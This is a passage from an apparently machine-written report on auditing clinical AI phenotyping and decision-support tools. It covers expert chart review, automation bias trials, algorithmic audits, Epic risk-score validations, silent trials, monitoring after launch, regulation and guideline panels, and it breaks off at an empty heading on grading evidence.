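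Shuffling is a fairly easy test, because it can put high urea beside normal creatinine, a combination many doctors would find odd. An expert who passes has shown only that real measurements go together in familiar ways. The analyst can make the test harder by taking the false profiles from simulated patients who form a single cloud with the same correlations as the real data, like those Lugner and colleagues generated for diabetes. If experts can't distinguish the real phenotypes from slices of that cloud, their approval is no evidence that the phenotypes are distinct types.

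*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar test with a tool that recommends insulin doses. The researchers made false explanations for ten cases by shuffling the patient features' supposed contributions to the dose, and didn't tell the doctors. Experts first checked that none of the false explanations resembled a plausible but rare case. A test of phenotypes should leave out that check, because the most plausible false profiles are the most likely to expose an expert who can find an explanation for any profile.

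### Deference to the computer

A reviewer who sees the computer's answer may adopt it, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2023 JAMA trial, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3.

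Explanations barely helped. When the biased model came with images highlighting what it had used, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. That drop was 2.3 points smaller than without explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlights showed the model relying on irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians could see this evidence of the error but mostly didn't use it.

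Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

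Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of such training, diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 14.0 points lower than those with error-free advice (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did no damage in the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases was about 28 points.

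One newer trial seems more favourable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

| Advice | Gain in accuracy over working alone | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
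|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list of five, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't. In the cases where the model performed equally well in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. The clearest lesson for an audit is to avoid giving reviewers a ranked list of phenotypes, because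 a list can look complete even when it omits the right answer, "none of these".

The evidence is stronger for warnings than for explanations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors received advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. A phenotyping tool has no usual accuracy to display, but it could show a red light when different clustering methods disagree about a patient.

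*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports the two experiments closest to treatment by phenotype. Doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented rare disease, and an AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, and the doctors could have discovered this because they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

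| | Drug works equally for everyone | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness the doctors estimated for the "highly sensitive" (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness they estimated for the "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, about 17 in every 100 "barely sensitive" patients stayed ill but would have recovered if the doctors had treated them as often as the others. The doctors had no other information about the patients, so it was sensible to follow the labels until they had reason to doubt them. Vinas and colleagues accept that real doctors know much more about their patients. But the doctors in the experiment still believed the labels after seeing 60 outcomes, so a hospital needs someone to compare outcomes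 and shouldn't count on its staff to notice from experience that a phenotype is useless.

### The case against expert review

All this evidence concerns experts who approve too much, but experts can also reject too much. Researchers cluster patients partly to find groups that medicine hasn't recognised, and a panel that approves only the phenotypes it recognises will discard any real discoveries.

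This worry is well grounded. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice, so some of their corrections must have made its answers worse. Those cases had known answers, but *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* points out that there is no gold standard for managing blood pressure and circulation in sepsis. When an expert disagrees with a phenotype about a patient with sepsis, the expert may be wrong.

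It is best to ask experts about errors in the records and the consequences of treatment, rather than whether a phenotype is familiar. An expert can spot long-standing kidney disease in a record without judging whether the phenotype exists. An expert can also predict what will happen to a patient given the treatment the label implies, and outcomes and biological tests can then show whether the prediction was right. This kind of review would reject a phenotype built on faulty data without rejecting a new one just because its profile is odd.

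This doesn't fully answer the objection, because experts base their predictions on what they already know. Suppose a phenotype implies withholding steroids from certain patients in septic shock. Many intensive care doctors would expect this to cause harm, but the VANISH reanalysis suggested that the steroid may harm some patients. Their prediction could be wrong for the patients in whom the phenotype is most useful.

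A panel should therefore have limited power to block a phenotype. If the panel finds a factual error, the team should correct the phenotype or drop it. If the panel only predicts harm, doctors should not use the phenotype to guide ordinary care, but researchers can still test it in stored blood samples, finished trials or a new trial with proper safeguards. If the panel merely finds a phenotype puzzling, it should record it as "unexplained" and leave it open to research. These rules may delay a real discovery by some years, which is a serious harm if the treatment saves lives, but a panel can't avoid that delay without exposing patients to many phenotypes that turn out to be wrong.

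### Making the review more reliable

Having reviewers first read each chart separately keeps one reviewer's mistakes from spreading to the others. If three reviewers each misjudge one chart in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of charts. A tool with a true error rate of 20% would then appear to have an error rate of about 22%, instead of 26% with a single reviewer. If the reviewers have influenced each other, or have all seen the same wrong label, the majority may be no more accurate than one reviewer.

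The direct evidence for an independent first reading is encouraging but limited. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 doctors examine simulated patients with sepsis and write down their own doses before an AI system recommended any. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. All of them chose their own doses first, so the study can't show how much that step contributed to their vigilance. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which made them more obvious than most wrong phenotypes.

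Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research in which advice improved diagnoses when doctors saw it before forming their own ideas but made little difference afterwards. That is a good reason to show advice early when treating patients, but an audit is meant to measure the tool, so the auditor wants the advice to make little difference to the reviewers' judgments.

Writing down a first answer doesn't stop people from abandoning it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of X-ray reading, participants answered before and after seeing the AI's opinion. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 among students, so the audit should count the first answer. If reviewers later see the label and change their minds, the analyst can record the change separately, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends,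 and look for answers that changed from right to wrong.

Reviewers can't defer to the tool's label if it is hidden and they can't guess it. *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* suggests that good blinding is possible. Senior radiologists reviewed 1,519 sets of diagnostic material without knowing whether a junior colleague or a computer had produced them. They guessed the source correctly in 26.8% of cases and wrongly in 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest. Charts are harder to blind, because a note about an unusual drug can reveal the phenotype. Asking reviewers to guess the tool's label after giving their own answer would show whether this happens, though a correct guess may only mean that the label was right.

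The argument for mixing specialties relies more on reasoning than on trials. Three intensive care doctors may all overlook the same sign of long-standing kidney disease that a kidney specialist might notice. Choosing one senior expert instead looks risky, because Sylolypavan and colleagues found little sign of a "super expert" among their consultants, although they didn't know who was senior and inferred expertise from how well each consultant's model performed. A mixed panel will probably disagree more than a uniform one, so a hospital shouldn't treat the mixed panel's lower kappa as a sign of worse reviewers.

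Combining the answers by majority vote can hide these differences without producing a better standard. When Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a model on the majority grade of all 11 consultants, it scored 0.25 on the new records, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Using only the consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well raised the score to 0.44. They recommend this kind of selection, but a model that labelled every patient stable would have scored 0.50, since half of the patients left alive. Selection could also exclude the best clinicians, because a model may fail to reproduce the grades of someone who weighs the evidence in a more complex way. A safer check on consistency is to include some charts twice and see whether each reviewer gives the same answer both times.

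The audit should report how often the reviewers disagreed about each phenotype and the error rate that each reviewer's answers imply. Suppose one reviewer's answers put the tool's error rate at 18% and another's put it at 31%. The average is 24.5%, just under the break-even rate of 25%, so a hospital that saw only the average might go ahead with treatment by phenotype. That would help its patients if the first reviewer is right but harm them if the second is, so the next step is to recheck the charts on which the two disagree.

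## Auditing the decision-support tool before and after it goes live

A decision-support tool shows a doctor the phenotype it has calculated for a patient, often with a suggested treatment. Even if the phenotype is sound, the tool might use an old result, show the phenotype too late, or word it so that doctors misunderstand it. Auditors need to test the whole tool in the hospital that will use it, and keep testing it once doctors start using it to treat patients.

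### The medical algorithmic audit

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) describe five steps for auditing a medical AI tool. The auditor defines the tool's purpose (scoping), traces where it could fail (mapping), collects documents, tests the tool, and decides what to do about the results (reflection). They adapted these steps from a framework that Raji and colleagues designed for AI in any industry. The audit looks for the worst mistake the tool could make, whereas most studies of medical AI report overall performance.

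The audit also counts a correct answer as an error if the program clearly reached it for a bad reason. For example, a program might recognise skin cancer by the ink marks surgeons draw on suspicious skin. It could do well in tests and then miss a cancer that nobody had marked.

A hypothetical sepsis tool illustrates the steps. It assigns adults with a suspected infection to one of four phenotypes six hours after they arrive in the emergency department. It suggests giving patients in phenotype 4 less intravenous fluid than usual.

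In the scoping step, the auditor writes down the tool's intended use, including the patients, staff and decision involved. Here, the tool helps a senior doctor decide how much fluid to give an adult with sepsis. The auditor also writes down the intended impact, such as fewer deaths and fewer days on a ventilator, and lists events that should never happen, such as a suggestion to restrict fluid in a patient who is bleeding heavily. The auditor can then compare this record with how staff actually use the tool. If bed managers start using the phenotype to decide who goes to intensive care, they are relying on the tool for a decision that nobody has tested it for.

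Mapping covers both the software and the care around it. The auditor might follow a lactate result from the blood sample to the laboratory, the patient's record, the tool and the doctor's screen. The auditor then follows the patient, noting who sees the label, what they do next and who would notice a mistake. Staff from the department need to help with this second map, because developers rarely know, for example, that nurses enter weights from memory when the scales are busy.

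The documents include a description of the training data, a summary of the model, a diagram of how data reach it, and the results of earlier tests. Liu and colleagues consider the full training data a low priority, because a program can make almost no errors on the patients it learned from and many on new ones. The auditor usually doesn't need the program's code, as long as the developer lets the hospital submit test cases and see the answers. For a phenotyping tool, the auditor should also ask for the centroids, as well as the averages and standard deviations used for scaling. Without them, nobody outside the company can calculate how far a patient is from each phenotype.

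### Listing the ways the tool could fail

Mapping includes a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from engineering. The team goes through the maps one step at a time and asks what could go wrong, why, what it would do to the patient and how anyone would find out. For the sepsis tool, part of the result might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Consequence | Detection | Response |
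|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine in the wrong unit | The laboratory changes its reporting system | Nearly everyone gets the same phenotype | Automatic check for impossible values | Switch the tool off and recheck recent patients |
| Lactate filled in with an average | Nobody ordered the test, or the result is late | A patient in shock gets the wrong phenotype | Count labels that rely on a filled-in lactate | Show no label until the result arrives |
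| Outdated label | The tool calculates the phenotype only once | Treatment suits the patient's condition six hours ago | Recalculate in a sample of patients | Remove the label after a set time |
| Old kidney disease read as new damage | The tool sees only today's results | Too little fluid for a dehydrated patient | Chart review of patients with high creatinine | Add earlier creatinine results to the display |
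| Patient does not have sepsis | The case definition is too broad | Treatment for the wrong disease | Compare with the diagnosis at discharge | Ask a doctor to confirm infection first |
| Label used for another purpose | Staff treat phenotype 4 as a severity score | Intensive care turns away patients who need it | Interview staff and compare admissions by phenotype | Retrain staff or hide the label from that team |

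The team then ranks the risks by scoring each one for severity, how often it is likely to occur and, where possible, how hard it is to detect, and combining the scores into a risk priority number. Suppose the sepsis team scores severity and occurrence from 1 to 4 and multiplies them. A unit error could kill a patient but might happen once in several years, so it gets 4 × 1 = 4. A filled-in lactate value is somewhat less dangerous but happens every day, so it gets 3 × 4 = 12 and the team deals with it first.

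The number can mislead, because a harmless display fault that happens every day would get 1 × 4 = 4, the same as the unit error. Liu and colleagues warn that the number only ranks risks. It doesn't measure safety, and a team shouldn't choose a value below which risks count as acceptable. It would be sensible to require a safeguard for every failure that could kill, whatever its number.

The analysis also depends on who takes part. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it has problems with reproducibility and completeness in clinical settings, so a second team might produce a different table. One purpose of testing is to find failures that neither team thought of.

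### Three ways to test the tool

In exploratory error analysis, the auditor reads every known error and looks for what the cases have in common. For the sepsis tool, the errors would be labels that chart reviewers judged wrong. The auditor also needs correct cases for comparison. Suppose reviewers find 40 wrong labels in 600 charts, and 16 of those 40 patients were transferred from another hospital. If 40% of all 600 patients were transferred, transferred patients would have the same error rate as the rest. If only 48 were transferred, the error rate would be 33% in transferred patients and 4% in the rest. A likely reason for that difference is that the tool starts its six-hour clock when the patient reaches the second hospital, after the first has already given fluids.

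Subgroup testing measures performance separately in different kinds of patient. Some subgroups can be defined by data already recorded, such as age, sex and ethnicity. Others, such as patients on dialysis, come from clinical knowledge, and someone may have to label them by hand. Error analysis can add more, like the transferred patients. Because many of these groups are small, a poor result in one is a reason to collect more cases, not proof of a failure mode. The hidden subgroups found in X-ray programs show why the auditor can't rely only on the categories in the database.

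Adversarial testing means giving a safe copy of the tool inputs likely to make it fail. Liu and colleagues describe work by DeGrave and colleagues, who showed that the letters marking left and right on a chest X-ray, and the position of the shoulders, could mislead a program for detecting COVID-19. An auditor of the sepsis tool could delete the lactate, shift the arrival time by an hour, or insert one result from another patient. For such inputs, the best output is often no phenotype. The tool fails the test if it returns a confident label for a record with a creatinine of 88 milligrams per decilitre.

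### The hip-fracture audit

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues applied this method to a program that detects hip fractures on X-rays. They had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. On 400 new images from the same hospital, half of them with fractures, the program had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. They then tested it on 81 images from Stanford University.

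| | Adelaide | Stanford, same threshold | Stanford, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 100% | 87.8% |

The program gives each image a score, and in Adelaide the researchers had decided to count any score above 0.62 as a fracture. At Stanford, that threshold missed 10 of the 40 fractures, which they say would make the program unusable there. The AUC barely changed because it depends only on the order of the scores, and fractures at Stanford still scored higher than healthy hips. To catch nearly all the fractures, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001. They chose that value after seeing the Stanford results, so it would probably do a little worse on new patients.

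A phenotyping tool also has thresholds, such as the assignment probability below which it returns "unclassified". A hospital that copies a threshold from elsewhere could have the same problem, even if the tool ranks the hospital's patients correctly.

The audit found other problems in the Adelaide images. The program made errors on ten of the 400 images, or 2.5%. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that several patients had abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease, which distorts bone. The team then searched all 400 images and found six such patients, and the program had been wrong about three of them. Three out of six is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 12% to 88%, but even 12% is nearly five times the overall rate.

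The program also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would easily have seen. The researchers had already tested it on different types of fracture, and its AUC was 1.000 for both moderate and severe displacement. A subgroup can have a perfect-looking AUC and contain a dangerous error, because a fracture can score higher than almost every healthy hip and still fall below the threshold. In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), Oakden-Rayner comments that the risks "were only detected via audit". That is fair for the abnormal bones and the displaced fracture, but the threshold problem was found in an ordinary test at a second hospital, so a hospital needs both an audit and ordinary testing.

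### Deciding what to do about the errors

In the reflection step, the developer can retrain the program with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, move the threshold or change the instructions for use. The hospital usually can't alter the program, but it can require a doctor to check the output, exclude some patients or stop using the tool.

For the hip program, the auditors recommended watching patients with deformed hips and excluding them if more cases confirmed the problem. This works only if staff can recognise these patients before the program runs. Liu and colleagues also worry that excluding patients could create a two-tier service, in which those excluded get worse care. With a phenotyping tool, they would be worse off only if treatment by phenotype helps.

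The hospital should report serious errors to the regulator even if a nurse or doctor caught them in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguard. Liu and colleagues want developers and users to do the audit together. They concede that few clinicians have both the medical and computing skills it requires, so a small hospital may need help from a larger one.

### What Epic's risk scores show about local testing

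The best evidence on how much a tool's performance can change between hospitals comes from risk scores supplied by Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds the records of more than 325 million patients. These scores estimate a patient's chance of an event, such as developing sepsis, but don't sort patients into phenotypes. They are easier to audit than phenotyping tools because the hospital can wait and see whether the predicted event happens, so an auditor should expect to find the problems of risk scores in phenotyping tools as well.

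*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 studies that had tested Epic's models in practice. It combined the results for five of the models and compared them with Epic's own figures.

| What the model predicts | Combined AUC | Epic's own AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 | 0.80 |
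| Sepsis | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death (End-of-Life Care Index) | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

One study tested the sepsis model at nine hospitals and found AUCs from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. The average was 0.65, but the variation matters more to a buyer because the average alone doesn't show how well the model would work at their hospital.

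Some of the gap between Epic's AUC of 0.89 and the results of the independent studies comes from the choice of patients. Two of the three studies of the End-of-Life Care Index included only people with cancer, and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73. Ranking patients by their risk of death is harder when all of them are seriously ill. The third study covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older and found an AUC of 0.82, much closer to Epic's figure.

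Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models. It pointed to an independent study of its newer sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients, and said it already advises customers to validate models locally. The reply is partly fair, because the newer model does perform better, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

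The study Epic mentioned, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Each system had first adjusted the model using its own past patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
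| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

These AUCs are good, but the second row shows the same problem as the hip program. On a scale from 0 to 100, a threshold of 14 at Michigan identified the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than the 40% of cases it already missed. Each hospital therefore still needed its own threshold after adjusting the model.

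The last row of the table affects how to read the others. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count wasn't ready, which excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases, because it caught 60% of the 70% that were included. That figure may be too harsh, since doctors had probably already recognised many of the excluded cases. But a hospital planning its staffing needs to know that the tool won't warn anyone about these patients.

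The live alerts could also have made the model look better than it was. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to do both. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the model was introduced, so this effect was probably small.

Epic's opioid risk score is an even clearer example of a good ranking with a poor threshold. *External Validation of Epic* (2026) tested it on about 705,000 patients in three health systems and found an AUC of 0.815. Yet the score flagged only 185 (8%) of the 2,362 patients who later had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. It also flagged 2,480 patients who had neither. A hospital that checked only the AUC would not have seen how many patients the alert missed.

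Many hospitals have not done such checks. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias.

### Silent trials

A hospital can test a tool on its own patients without risk to them in a silent trial. The tool runs on live data, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its output. Researchers can then compare the output with what happened to the patients.

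A silent trial can find problems that a test on stored records can't. In a research database, a lactate result is usually listed under the time when the nurse took the blood. In the working hospital, the tool receives the result perhaps 50 minutes later. At the six-hour mark, the tool may therefore lack results it had for every patient in the research data, and it will fill in the missing values or return a different phenotype. The trial also shows how often the data feed breaks, how many patients the tool can't classify and whether each phenotype is as common as the developer found.

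A silent trial can also measure the local error rate if clinicians review charts, but a short trial includes few patients with a rare phenotype. Suppose the sepsis tool runs silently on 300 patients and puts 30 of them in phenotype 4. If 6 of those 30 labels are wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 39%, which includes the earlier break-even rate of 25%. To narrow this range, the hospital would have to run the trial for longer or combine its results with those of similar hospitals.

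*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched the literature from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 of 891 articles. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the output against what was true of the patients at that hospital, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The review also found relatively little on how staff would work with the tool.

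Silent trials still have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The international project CANAIRI, which McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, is developing some. McCradden, who leads the project, wants silent trials to become mandatory. That seems right for a tool that influences treatment, because a silent trial poses no risk to patients. But the rule would achieve little if hospitals could satisfy it by reporting an AUC alone.

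Even a careful silent trial depends on a good reference standard. *The silent trial*, a study of a program that reads kidney ultrasounds, counted a child's kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery. Its researchers acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. If a surgeon operates unnecessarily, a program that correctly called the kidney healthy will appear wrong.

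The hospital also needs enough patients, staff who understand AI, and somewhere to store the data and the model. *The silent trial* adds to this list a clinician who will argue for the project and find money for it. These demands help explain why a hospital might skip the trial, although it would need much the same people to monitor the tool later.

### Whether patients do better

A silent trial can't show how doctors will respond to the tool, because they don't see its output. They might ignore it, follow its wrong labels (the automation bias described earlier) or order so many extra tests that other patients wait longer. A hospital can get some evidence by showing doctors the tool's output for past patients, but they may act differently when they know nobody will be harmed.

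*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge a tool by whether it improves patients' outcomes, as they would a drug. It recommends silent trials as a cheaper step to help choose the best model before a randomised trial.

Hospitals often choose a before-and-after study instead, which compares patients treated before a tool's launch with those treated afterwards. In 2026, one such study in *NEJM AI* linked a deterioration alert to lower mortality. Such a result is encouraging, and unlike an AUC, it concerns something patients care about. But other things also change over time, such as staffing, the season and other treatments, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from the tool's.

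A sepsis tool can make mortality appear to fall without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 20 of them die, a mortality of 20%. After launch, the tool helps doctors find 50 patients with milder sepsis whom they would previously have missed, and one of them dies. Mortality among patients diagnosed with sepsis is now 21 out of 150, or 14%, but the same 21 people would have died without the tool. Researchers can avoid this error by counting deaths among everyone with a suspected infection.

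A better design would be to introduce the tool one ward at a time, in random order, and compare wards that have it with those still waiting for it in the same months. This costs little more than an ordinary launch, since most hospitals can't train all their staff at once anyway. It also helps separate the tool's effect from gradual hospital-wide improvement.

### Monitoring after launch

A tool that passes every test can become less accurate later, a change known as drift. This can happen when the laboratory buys a new machine, the hospital starts admitting patients from a different area, or doctors begin ordering lactate earlier. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, describes research on the period after development as scattered and inconsistent in its methods, so hospitals have to work out much of the detail themselves.

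The easiest check is to monitor the tool's inputs and outputs automatically. Each week, the computer can record the average of every variable, the share of missing values and the share of patients in each phenotype. If 13% of patients normally belong to phenotype 4, a week with 100 patients should have about 13. A count of 25 would be more than three standard deviations above that, so someone should look for the cause. It might be an outbreak of severe infection or a fault in the data, and reading a few patients' charts will usually show which.

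Automatic checks can't tell whether labels are right, so clinicians have to keep reviewing charts after the tool goes live. By then, the tool can change the outcomes they see. Suppose a risk score flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would get worse under usual care. If the alert leads to treatment that prevents this in 20 of them, only 20% of flagged patients get worse instead of 40%, and the score looks less accurate because the treatment worked. For phenotypes, reviewers can reduce this problem by judging the label mainly on evidence from before the treatment it prompted.

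The tool should also keep an override log, which records the label, what the doctor did, when and, if possible, why. A cluster of overrides can reveal a failure mode within days. If doctors on one ward keep rejecting phenotype 4 for patients on dialysis, the auditor knows which charts to read. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because doctors may agree with the tool or may have stopped thinking about it. Chart review can help distinguish the two. If reviewers find that 20% of labels are wrong but doctors override only 10% of all labels, at least half of the wrong labels were not overridden.

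Too many alerts can make doctors stop paying attention. Wong and colleagues found that only 2% to 4% of the newer sepsis model's alerts were followed by sepsis within four hours. They suggest silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first. A phenotyping tool could similarly notify the doctor only when a new label would change the treatment.

The hospital should decide before launch what would make it stop using the tool. Liu and colleagues recommend hard stop thresholds, minimum performance levels below which the hospital immediately removes the tool. For example, reviewers might read 50 random charts each month, and the hospital would remove the tool if 10 or more labels were wrong.

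| True error rate | Chance of stopping in a given month |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 25% | 84% |

If a tool's error rate reached the break-even rate of 25%, the rule would usually catch it within a month, and almost certainly within two. But over a year, the rule would have about a 26% chance of stopping a tool whose error rate never rose above 10%. That seems acceptable if stopping means a pause of a few days while reviewers read more charts. With two reviewers per chart, the monthly review would take about 33 hours, which the hospital should include in the cost of the tool.

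Someone must also have the authority to switch the tool off at any hour. A reasonable arrangement lets the senior doctor on duty suspend it without asking the developer or a committee, and requires the hospital's safety team to review it before anyone turns it back on. This prevents a faulty tool from running all weekend and makes a mistaken suspension easy to reverse. Liu and colleagues point out that sudden withdrawal can also do harm, for example if staff no longer remember how to manage without the tool. For treatment by phenotype, the hospital should therefore keep a written protocol for usual care and make sure new doctors learn it.

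An updated tool should go through much of the process again. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study kept the old sepsis model running silently after the new one took over the alerts, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new model did better at every site. Before switching to a new version of a phenotyping tool, a hospital could run it silently beside the current one and review the charts of patients whom the two versions assign to different phenotypes.

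### What the law requires

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify for the exemption under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026, also considers how urgent the decision is, because doctors have little time to check a recommendation when the decision is urgent.

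The sepsis tool could easily fail the condition about independent review. A doctor can check a rule to act when lactate is above 4, but not a comparison of 29 scaled variables with four centroids. The display could list the measurements that most influenced the label and show how close the patient was to the second-nearest phenotype, so the doctor could at least spot a wrong value. But a doctor treating septic shock may have only minutes to look at it. If a tool doesn't meet the conditions, its developer generally has to treat it as a medical device and may need the FDA's permission to sell it.

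Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified health-record systems to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including how those tools were trained and tested. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping much of this requirement. A hospital would therefore be wise to require the information in its contract, which would still apply if the rule changed.

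The European Union's AI Act treats much medical AI as high-risk, including medical devices that need an independent safety assessment. Developers of such systems must manage risks, document the data and design the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals must assign competent staff to that oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties have been delayed until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, the EU's existing rules for medical devices still apply.

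## What a guideline panel needs before it recommends treatment by phenotype

A guideline panel needs stronger evidence than a single hospital does, especially about patients assigned to the wrong phenotype. A hospital that audits its own tool can switch it off when patients are harmed. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that an expert panel writes for everyone who treats a condition, so it also reaches hospitals that have done no audits.

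### How a recommendation spreads an error

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) presents the current international guideline for sepsis, produced by a panel of 69 people from 23 countries. Most doctors will see such a document only in shortened form. *Compliance with the 2021 surviving sepsis campaign Hour-1 Bundle* describes an example from a referral hospital in Rwanda. Staff there wrote a local guideline from the campaign's "bundle", a short list of treatments for the first hour. They then trained the emergency and intensive care staff in one-hour sessions and displayed a summary. This is a sensible way to spread sound advice, but if the advice depended on a phenotype, the summary would probably leave out the assignment probabilities and the list of excluded patients.

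Suppose a phenotype rule restricts fluid in dehydrated patients with long-standing kidney disease, who make up 4% of sepsis patients, and raises their mortality by 15 percentage points. A hospital with 300 sepsis patients a year would treat 12 such patients and have about two extra deaths. If about 60 of its sepsis patients die in a normal year, that number varies by about 7 in either direction by chance, so nobody would notice the extra deaths. Across 1,000 such hospitals, the rule would cause 1,800 extra deaths a year. Doctors following a shared rule would make the same mistake with the same kind of patient everywhere, whereas their own mistakes vary from one hospital to the next.

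The error could also last for years. The 2026 sepsis panel kept several statements from the 2021 edition without a new evidence review, including most of those on mechanical ventilation. Its members voted again on each statement and kept only those for which they expected no important new evidence. That is reasonable for well-tested treatments, but evidence about the minority of patients placed in the wrong phenotype is unlikely to appear unless someone looks for it.

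### Grading the evidence

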